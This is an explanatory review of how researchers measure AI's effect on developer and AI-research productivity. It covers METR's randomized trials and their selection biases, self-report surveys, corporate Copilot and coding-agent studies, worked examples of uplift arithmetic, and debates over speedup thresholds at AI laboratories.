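# Measuring how much AI speeds up software development and research

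## What it means to say that AI speeds up work

Programmers were among the first professionals to adopt generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The early tools suggested the next line or two while the programmer typed. A coding agent, by contrast, takes a request in ordinary language, reads the existing program, writes a change, runs it and corrects its own mistakes over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used agents, and a programmer can keep several running at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in mid-August 2026 agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor.

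Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, a set of code changes that colleagues review before it joins the project. The software that stores a project's code logs every pull request, so they are easy to count and appear in most arguments about productivity. They are a poor unit for measuring it because one pull request may correct a spelling mistake and the next may replace a payment system.

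To say that AI speeds up work is to claim an uplift, which is the factor or percentage by which AI raises the productivity of a person or group compared with the same people working without it. An uplift of 1.5x means they are 50% more productive. Uplift is hard to measure because researchers can estimate but never observe the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done in the same period without AI. If a developer finishes a feature with an agent's help, there is no record of how long it would have taken her without one. Her figures from last year are a weak substitute, because she has gained experience since then, the project has grown and the team may have changed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has also pointed out that people shift their time toward tasks that AI has made quicker, so without AI she would have spent the period on partly different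 work.

### How researchers estimate uplift

A randomized trial comes closest to a direct comparison. Typically, developers list tasks they already plan to do, and researchers randomly decide whether AI is allowed on each one, then compare completion times. Because the assignment is random, the two sets of tasks differ on average only in the use of AI, so the difference in completion times measures AI's effect on those tasks.

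A trial's estimate depends on which developers and tasks enter it. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a trial it began in late 2025, some developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing by hand. One admitted to leaving out issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Here it lowers the estimate by removing the tasks on which AI helps most. Trials are also expensive, and will probably become more so as the half of the work done without AI takes relatively longer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, so two trials a year apart are hard to compare.

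Self-reports are people's own estimates of how much AI helped them. They cost little, can cover any kind of work, and can be collected from staff whom a company would never ask to give up AI for a month. But respondents have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI, and their answers depend on what the question leads them to imagine. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate of how much AI sped up their tasks was 3x, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI. Developers in METR's first trial, in early 2025, also overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

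Records of code and AI usage don't rely on people's memories. Companies already have logs of who merged what and transcripts of what people asked their agents to do, and these cover far more work than any trial could. But the records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, so the analyst has to estimate it. METR (2026) did this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on those tasks.

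Two things inflate these estimates of time saved. People use agents for the jobs agents do well, so the transcripts contain many of the tasks that are missing from trials. Some of the work also would not have been done without AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls its estimate based on the code of OpenAI's Codex an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

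Benchmarks often come up in the same debate, but they do not measure uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, scored by how many an AI system solves alone. Chan and colleagues note that such tests leave out vague objectives, work over long periods and coordination between projects, so a rising score is evidence that AI is getting closer to doing research but does not show how far it has to go. They recommend tracking several measures together, including software logs of how researchers divide their hours, because they think no single measure follows automation closely enough.

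### Four quantities in one working week

The dispute is liveliest over AI research itself, which involves more than writing code. A researcher chooses a question (would a different mix of training data make the model better at mathematics?), designs an experiment, writes the code, gathers the data, runs the experiment on a large computer cluster and works out what the results mean. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, sorts these tasks by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power and interpret surprises. Research engineers write and debug code, build datasets and keep experiments from crashing. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering.

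Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of over sixty tasks in six groups: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the list still makes it harder to mistake progress on one task for progress on the whole job.

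"AI speeds up work" can refer to four quantities. Time per task is how many hours a given piece of work takes. A developer's output is the amount of finished code she delivers in a week. A researcher's output is the amount of useful research she completes, and researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies that output at constant computing power. The pace of AI progress, or research pace, is how fast a laboratory's AI improves, which depends on both labor and computing power.

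Researcher uplift needs a sharper definition than the others because people use the word "productivity" so loosely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it as the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its present AI tools and having no AI but a staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times faster. By this definition, a 4x uplift would be enormous, worth much more than hiring four times as many people. A company whose AI does 90% of the work may have an uplift far below 10x.

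An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. Ruth works 40 hours a week at an AI laboratory and, without AI, completes one experiment a week. Each experiment needs ten pull requests, which take two hours each. She spends the other 20 hours choosing the question, designing the test, watching the run, reading the results and explaining them to colleagues. Then she gets a coding agent, which cuts her time on each pull request to 30 minutes but doesn't speed up the rest of her work.

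Ruth cannot run four times as many experiments, because each one still takes 20 hours of work besides the pull requests. She completes one and a half a week, spending 7.5 hours on 15 pull requests and 30 hours on the other work. In the remaining 2.5 hours she writes five more pull requests that she would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a dashboard and some tidier charts. She now writes twice as many pull requests, but her research output has risen by only half, not counting any benefit from the dashboard.

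If everyone at the laboratory gains as much as Ruth but its stock of computers stays the same, researchers will spend more time waiting for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's rough formula multiplies staff speed to the power 0.55 by computing power to the power 0.45. For Ruth's laboratory, that gives 1.5 to the power 0.55, or about 1.25. In the same estimate, better methods account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs account for the remaining third, which Ruth's agent does not affect. The overall gain is therefore two thirds of 1.25 plus one third, or about 1.17.

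| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pull request | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 4x |
| Ruth's pull requests per week | 10 | 20 | 2x |
| Ruth's experiments per week | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5x |
| Pace of the laboratory's AI progress | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17x |

The last row is the least certain. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, and these would give 1.09x and 1.22x. The example also understates the benefit of AI in one respect, because it fixes the recipe for an experiment. Ruth's research would gain more if she could replace some of her deliberation with extra trial runs, or if the agent also helped her read results.

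The gap narrows in the same way when the starting figure is real. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimates a researcher uplift of about 2.8x and research progress about 1.77x as fast, which corresponds to the 1.25 at Ruth's laboratory. Kwa, a researcher at METR, stresses that some of his colleagues disagree.

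### Why the number matters

Speeding up AI research, unlike speeding up accounting, produces better AI, which can speed up the research again. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether this loop would keep accelerating or stall, but most accepted that runaway acceleration was possible and warranted preparation. One way to prepare is to set a speedup threshold, a stated level of AI-driven acceleration that triggers some action.

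Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be running, or Anthropic must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to extra computing power or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, according to Rodriguez in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement).

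In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later METR, after 11 weeks inside the company, estimated that the pace of improvement was roughly double that of a year earlier (range 1.3x to 3x) and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, reads its report as evidence that Anthropic has already met the threshold. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

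A regulator who mistook the fourfold speedup in Ruth's coding for a fourfold speedup in research would raise the alarm about a laboratory that was moving 17% faster. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling the pace of AI progress takes a researcher uplift of about 5.3x.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a threshold, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Others want states to deter one another from letting AI research accelerate past an agreed point, which assumes that a government could tell when a rival had done so.

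Some researchers hold that users overestimate their gains because they can't observe how long the work would have taken without AI. Others hold that the gains are already large, and that trials miss them because the people and tasks that benefit most are left out. A third group accepts that coding has become much faster but doubts that this has produced much more finished software, since someone still has to decide what to build, review it and get people to use it. The AI laboratories report that AI now does a large part of their own work and has begun to speed up their research. Some think that careful investigators with inside access can tell when the pace of research has crossed a threshold such as doubling, while others think the estimates are too uncertain to trigger any action, especially when made from abroad.

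## The case that users overestimate their gains

The best evidence that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Developers took 19% longer to do their work when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) presents this as a result about the tools of early 2025, and METR now doubts that the slowdown still holds. The trial remains important because much of the evidence for large gains consists of people's own estimates, which researchers have rarely checked against measurements.

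### METR's trial of early 2025

The 16 participants all worked regularly on large open-source projects. Most had been software engineers for over a decade. On average, they had spent five years on the project they used in the trial and made 1,500 contributions to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. One was jsdom, which a participant describes on domenic.me as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid participants $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task, because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards.

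Each developer first listed issues, meaning bug reports, feature requests and other work items that a project tracks. These were tasks they wanted to do anyway, broken into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. If they could, they were free to use any tool, or no AI if they didn't expect it to help. Otherwise, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

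The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field experiments counted pull requests or lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. In METR's trial, the developer submitted a pull request, another contributor usually reviewed it, and the developer logged the time spent before and after the review. Most participants also recorded their screens, and METR's staff labeled 143 hours of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds.

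Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Although 93% had used language models such as ChatGPT before, only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave each developer a half-hour training call. They finished most of the issues in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

The developers completed 136 issues with AI available and 110 without. The issues with AI available took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder. The developers had forecast that these issues would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of AI among issues with the same forecast length, which lowered the estimated slowdown to 19%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably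 compatible with the data) was 2% to 39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

Before the results came in, METR had also asked outside experts to predict them.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, before the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, before the result | −38% |
| The developers, before each issue | −24% |
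| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| METR's measurement | +19% |

Even after doing the work, the developers overestimated AI's benefit by 39 percentage points. The small sample casts more doubt on the size of the slowdown than on the existence of this gap. If AI had slowed them by only 2%, the bottom of the interval, they would still have overestimated its benefit by 22 points.

The developers had a reasonable sense of time. On the issues where METR could check, their own logs gave a slowdown of 24% and the length of the screen recordings gave 25%. Their forecasts also correlated fairly well with how long the issues actually took (about 0.6). The more time a developer expected AI to save on an issue, the smaller the slowdown, and there was no slowdown on issues where they forecast a saving of a third or more. They seem to have ranked tasks correctly but greatly overestimated the overall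 savings. The breakdown by expected savings relies on small subsets of the data, but if it holds, people's reports could be a decent guide to which tasks AI suits best but a poor guide to how much time it saves.

It isn't clear why the gap arose. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison for the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work "does not fully speak to" this question. The screen recordings suggest some possible reasons. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Work that takes less effort may feel shorter than it is, though participants disagreed about whether AI made the work easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, so they probably got something from it besides speed.

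### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and subsets of the data. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. They caution against relying on any single one, because the trial was too small to test them all separately.

One of the five factors is developers' overestimate of how much AI helped them. Developers who wrongly thought AI was helping had no reason to stop using it, though they were free to. If they had known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the average effect should have been no worse than zero.

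A second factor is expertise. AI slowed developers more on issues where they rated themselves as experienced and needed little reference material. It could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One participant, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Maintainers who had looked after the same code for years had less to learn from a model.

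The size of the projects added to the problem. Participants described the AI making odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. Much of what they knew about their projects was also not written down, so the AI had no access to it. For example, a line of code might look pointless but have to stay because some old data depends on it.

Finally, the output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on issues where they could use AI. One participant lost at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.

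Becker and colleagues consider six explanations for the slowdown unlikely, most of them possible flaws in the trial itself. An unfamiliar editor does not seem to be the cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Few developers used AI when it was forbidden, with three cases in 54 recordings. Developers left seven assigned issues undone without AI and six with it, but those who finished all their issues were still 21% slower with AI. About 12% of issues had not gone through review by the end, so METR estimated their review times. Even under extreme assumptions about those times, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

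One possible explanation for the slowdown, still unresolved, is that developers did more on each issue when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, though the difference could be chance. But developers who said their issues had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

### Objections to the trial

METR studied only sixteen developers and did not choose them at random. Becker and colleagues recalculated the confidence interval in several ways, some of which allowed for the resemblance between issues from the same developer, and most gave similar results. The most cautious method repeatedly resampled developers and then issues, and gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at 2% and would not have to widen much to include zero, so the claim that AI slowed these developers down is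 only moderately secure. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to most software developers.

Critics also point to developers' inexperience with Cursor. Those who had used it before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and excluding up to the first eight issues each developer did with AI made little difference. But almost nobody in the trial had used Cursor for long. The only participant who reported more than 50 hours on it was roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. Including him moves the estimate for experienced users to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether skilled users gain, and Becker and colleagues leave open the possibility that Cursor takes a long time to master.

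vale.rocks' *Micros* (2025) objects to the setting. These were large, mature projects and the participants knew them intimately, which is where AI has least to offer. Cursor also differed in some cases from their usual tools. Becker and colleagues agree about the setting, and count both the familiarity and the size of the projects among the likely causes. They say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

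Becker and colleagues anticipated the objection that the tools they studied would become outdated, and it has become stronger with time. In early evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution to issues from the same projects, though it left out documentation and tests. They wrote that AI might soon speed up even these developers if progress continued.

The trial could not test whether people who depended on AI had stayed out of it because they would have lost AI on half their tasks. No one gave this reason during recruitment, but after the trial one participant said he would be unlikely to join another because of it.

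The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is limited, because as of May 2026 METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared developers' beliefs about AI with experimental measurements of the same people. Surveys in general report larger gains than experiments. But METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so some of that difference may come from real improvement in the tools.

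### The repeat that began in August 2025

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks on 143 projects. The new recruits worked on a wider range of software, including smaller and newer projects. METR cut developers' pay to $50 an hour. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during the trial.

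| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers has changed sign, but both new intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. If long experience and large projects make AI unhelpful, as the first trial suggests, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

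Some posts nonetheless presented the −18% as proof of a productivity boost, and the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warned readers against them. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this on conversations with participants. It calls the trial's own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Why METR calls the new figures unreliable

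A growing share of the developers METR approached would not agree to do half their work without AI, so the trial lacks the people with the highest expectations of AI. If those people gain more than others, their absence makes the measured speedup too small. The first trial showed that high expectations don't prove high gains. But in that trial, AI's effect on developers' speed was most favorable on the issues where they expected the most from it, which gives some support to METR's assumption that the absent developers' gains are large.

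Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks, which biases the result in the same direction. When discussing which tasks to submit, one participant compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Suppose a developer named Omar has ten tasks. Seven are ordinary jobs on which AI saves a little time, and three are long, tedious jobs that an agent does well.

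| Omar's tasks | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Suited to agents | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |

All ten tasks would take 32 hours without AI and 17.1 hours with it, a saving of 47%. But Omar doesn't want to risk a coin flip assigning him to do a six-hour task by hand, so he submits only the seven ordinary tasks. Those take 14 hours without AI and 12.6 with it, so the trial measures a saving of 10%. That figure is correct for the tasks he submitted, but more data on tasks like these would not reveal the larger saving across all ten.

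The distortion across a whole trial depends on how many developers behave like Omar. METR's regression averages the proportional change on each task, so long and short tasks count equally. By that method, the true saving on his ten tasks is about 39%. If 40% of developers withheld tasks as he did and the other 60% submitted everything, the trial would report about 31%. That bias is moderate, and METR also says the bias is limited because the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. The people who refused to take part at all are harder to account for, because the trial has no data on them.

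METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason people held back, and that the pay cut made it worse. A developer might put up with some slow work by hand at $150 an hour, but fewer will at $50. The lower pay therefore also biases the estimate toward too small a speedup. It makes the comparison with the first trial unreliable too, because the returning developers had newer tools as well as a third of the pay.

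Some developers failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The effect on the results depends on which tasks they abandoned, but these were probably the long ones, which would make the measured saving too small. Suppose Omar submits all ten tasks and gives up on the six-hour jobs whenever he has to do them by hand. The tasks he completes without AI then average 2 hours, and those he completes with AI average 1.71 hours. The saving appears to be 14.5%, but it is really 47%. Adjusting for forecast length doesn't help, because no long tasks done by hand remain for comparison.

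Agents caused a different measurement problem, because developers would start one and then work on something unrelated while it ran. If a developer waits 30 minutes for an agent and spends 20 of them on another job, she might log 30 minutes or 10. Logging the full 30 makes AI look slower than it is, but forgetting the time she spent checking on the agent makes it look faster. METR considers such developers' recorded times unreliable.

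A trial that times one task at a time also misses any gain from running several agents at once. In METR's study of its own staff's Claude Code transcripts, the person with the largest time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings, and the extra jobs may have been less valuable. Still, it concluded that its trials may understate what AI can do.

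It's unclear which way two smaller problems bias the results. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The measured times would understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests with it, and overstate the benefit if their code was sloppier. Others said they now choose different kinds of tasks to suit AI's strengths, so even an accurate measure of time saved wouldn't show how much more valuable their work had become.

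METR considers these problems less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks, and concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers.

### An outside attempt to estimate what is missing

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger writing as TFD (2026) used METR's published data to ask how large the missing gains might be. TFD found a speedup of 6% across all tasks. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the highest was 25%.

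TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. The missing tasks would have the same extra gain as the tasks with large forecast savings, and the missing developers would resemble the developer with the 25% speedup. Averaging these groups with the observed ones gives a speedup of about 20%.

TFD chose assumptions that favor high speedups, including the one-hour cutoff, and does not present 20% as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because the method can only fill the gaps with gains like those already in the data, and the tasks that people refused to submit may be quite unlike the ones they submitted. The participant who avoided 20-hour jobs expected AI to make them ten times as fast. TFD does show that the data contain no sign of doublings in speed. If these developers were working two or three times as fast, nearly all of the gain must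 have come from people and tasks missing from the data.

### Other ways to run the experiment

METR has listed several alternatives to its original design. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, so that people accept random assignment and finish what they start. Cost is an obstacle, because at $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $300 in one arm of the trial and $3,000 in the other. Short experiments also leave little room for large projects.

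Another option is to randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks. But half the participants would have to give up AI entirely, so more people would refuse to take part. The results would also be noisier, because differences in skill largely cancel out when each developer works under both conditions. With 57 developers in two groups, a few unusually fast people in one group could hide the effect of AI.

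METR could also set everyone the same task, which would remove any choice over what to submit. But this would give up the main strength of its 2025 trial, that developers did real work. Becker and colleagues had criticized earlier experiments for using artificial tasks. In one, by Peng and colleagues, AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a job unlike most software work and similar to examples the AI had probably seen in training.

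To account for participants who use several agents at once, METR suggests letting them work on several issues at the same time or giving them larger issues to divide among agents. It would then be hard to tell how many hours each issue took. Researchers would have to compare total output instead, and AI can change what people choose to produce.

The remaining methods don't need a comparison group working without AI. METR can study the records developers leave behind, such as the roughly 4% of contributions on the code-hosting site GitHub that Claude Code writes. The weak point is again the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's transcript study checked its language model's estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and were more often too high than too low. When several of the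 same staff estimated their own speedups, every answer was lower than the speedup calculated from the transcripts. Epoch AI also describes the model-generated estimates behind its study of OpenAI's Codex as noisy.

Questionnaires are cheaper still, and METR hopes that careful wording, combined with time-use studies, will make them more accurate. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, rather than employees, how much more valuable the employees' work has become. All of these people still have to imagine a working month without AI, and the developers of 2025 misjudged how they would have done without it.

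METR also continues to test what agents can do alone. These tests don't need volunteers willing to work without AI, but an agent can pass one without producing work that people would accept. According to METR's *Notes*, its running list of informal research updates, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

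*METR's developer productivity research* questions whether a controlled experiment is still practical now that nearly everyone uses AI. By late November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no newer trial of developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's review of Anthropic that autumn drew on company data and interviews, and that METR treated informal staff polls, which put the speedup as high as 12x, as very weak evidence.

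## The case that the gains are large

METR's repeat trial lost many of the people who expect most from AI, so evidence for large gains has to come from elsewhere. Several companies have run experiments in which AI made developers faster, and engineers at Microsoft merged more work after they started using coding agents. Users also report large gains, and many refuse to go back to working without AI.

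### Experiments with code suggestions

The best-known result comes from an experiment run in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned some of the programmers access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested lines and whole functions as people typed. Both groups could search the web. Programmers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. Timing ended when the code passed all twelve tests.

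Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The four slowest people all worked without Copilot, but the result held when Peng and colleagues left them out. Programmers who coded for more hours a day gained most, as did those aged 25 to 44. Less experienced programmers also seemed to gain more, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

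These participants underestimated Copilot's effect, guessing on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%, whereas METR's developers overestimated their gains three years later. People in the control group, who had seen only a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate, so the guesses probably reflect what people expect of such a tool more than what happened during the task.

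*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, calls the result from Peng's team the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, although the figure comes from one two-hour exercise. The consulting firm McKinsey found savings of a similar size in an experiment on more than forty of its own developers. Several members of Peng's team worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, measured how Copilot affected developers' ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers before the rest. The companies designed and ran the experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and the researchers analyzed the data. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot raised the number of completed tasks, counted as pull requests, by 26%. The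 standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

The pooled figure combines companies with different gains. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites increases of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

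Google tested its own tools on a harder assigned task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) recruited 96 Google engineers who were proficient in C++ and had worked there for at least a year. The engineers had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product. They started from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and finished when all the tests passed. The researchers randomly chose who could use three AI features in Google's code editor. One completed lines, one adjusted pasted code to fit its surroundings, and one edited code in response to plain-language requests.

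The engineers with AI were about 21% faster after Paradis and colleagues adjusted for experience and other factors, but the confidence interval was wide. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for proficiency and familiarity with the task. Senior engineers finished sooner than junior ones, which does not mean that they gained more from AI. Engineers who spent more of their day coding appeared to gain more, but that difference could be due to chance.

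Borg and colleagues ran a two-part experiment in late 2024 with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. In the first part, some of them added a feature to a Java web application, and those who used AI assistants took 30.7% less time at the median. The researchers treat this part as observational, so differences between the people may explain some of the gap. They then randomly assigned the remaining participants to extend one of the resulting versions without AI. These developers took about as long whether or not the original author had used AI, so in this experiment extra work for the next developer did not offset the time saved.

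They also summarize a six-week trial at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 participants completed Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot. The participants least proficient in Python gained the most. Together with the results for freelancers and the three companies, this suggests that AI helps less experienced people more. The developers in METR's first trial were experts on their own projects, so their slowdown and these speedups could both be correct.

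### Companies that adopted coding agents

Early Copilot mostly completed code that a developer was already writing. The best evidence on agents, which take over more of the job, comes from Microsoft's internal rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, GitHub's equivalent, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compares engineers who took up either tool in the week of January 5 with engineers who never used them. Nobody had to give up AI, so the study includes enthusiasts who would have refused to join METR's trial.

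Adopters and non-users already differed before the rollout, so a direct comparison would mislead. Murphy-Hill and colleagues split a sample of non-users into ten groups and used each group's daily pull requests over the previous 15 months to model those of the adopters. They projected the model forward to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. Repeating the calculation with a fictitious rollout in October 2025 gave a change of −1.1%, which is consistent with zero. If the 24% had come from an existing difference between the groups, this test would probably have revealed it.

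The gain also lasted, at an estimated 29% in February and 20% in March and April, with intervals that overlap heavily. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that the benefit of the editor Cursor in open-source projects disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the newer tools may explain the difference, as may their own method, which follows the same engineers throughout.

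Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. Having a lot of routine coding in a week could increase both agent use and pull requests, so the researchers treat this as an association. Gains were largest for junior engineers and senior managers, and for the newest and longest-serving staff. The newest staff's output may have risen anyway as they learned the job.

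The 24% is the gain from adding agents for Microsoft engineers who already had access to older versions of Copilot for several years, so it isn't a comparison with working without AI. If that gain multiplied with the 26% that Cui and colleagues found for code suggestions, the combined effect would be about 1.56x, but nobody has measured the two together.

The main weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt an agent. The October test makes a long-standing difference between adopters and other engineers unlikely, but it can't rule out that some adopted an agent because they were about to start a busy stretch of coding. The result also depends on counting merged pull requests, which favors people who submit work in small pieces. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they work for a company that sells AI tools. Randomized field experiments with earlier tools have had conflicting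 results, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite two that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did randomize people in *(Im)Paired Programming*, a much smaller study. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Both groups had some AI, so the study measures the advantage of an agent over a restricted chatbot.

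Larger claims for agents come from weaker evidence. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian bank engineer who used four agents to deliver a project in nine weeks. The bank had planned 18 weeks for a team of four, so he used about an eighth of the planned labor. But the plan may have overestimated the labor needed, and the study covers one project with no control group.

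| Study | Participants and tool | Measure | Result | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, code suggestions | Time on a set task | 55.8% less | 2.3x |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers, code suggestions | Pull requests | 26% more | 1.26x |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, three AI features | Time on a set task | About 21% less | About 1.3x |
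| Borg and colleagues | Mostly professional developers, AI assistants | Time to add a feature | 30.7% less | 1.4x |
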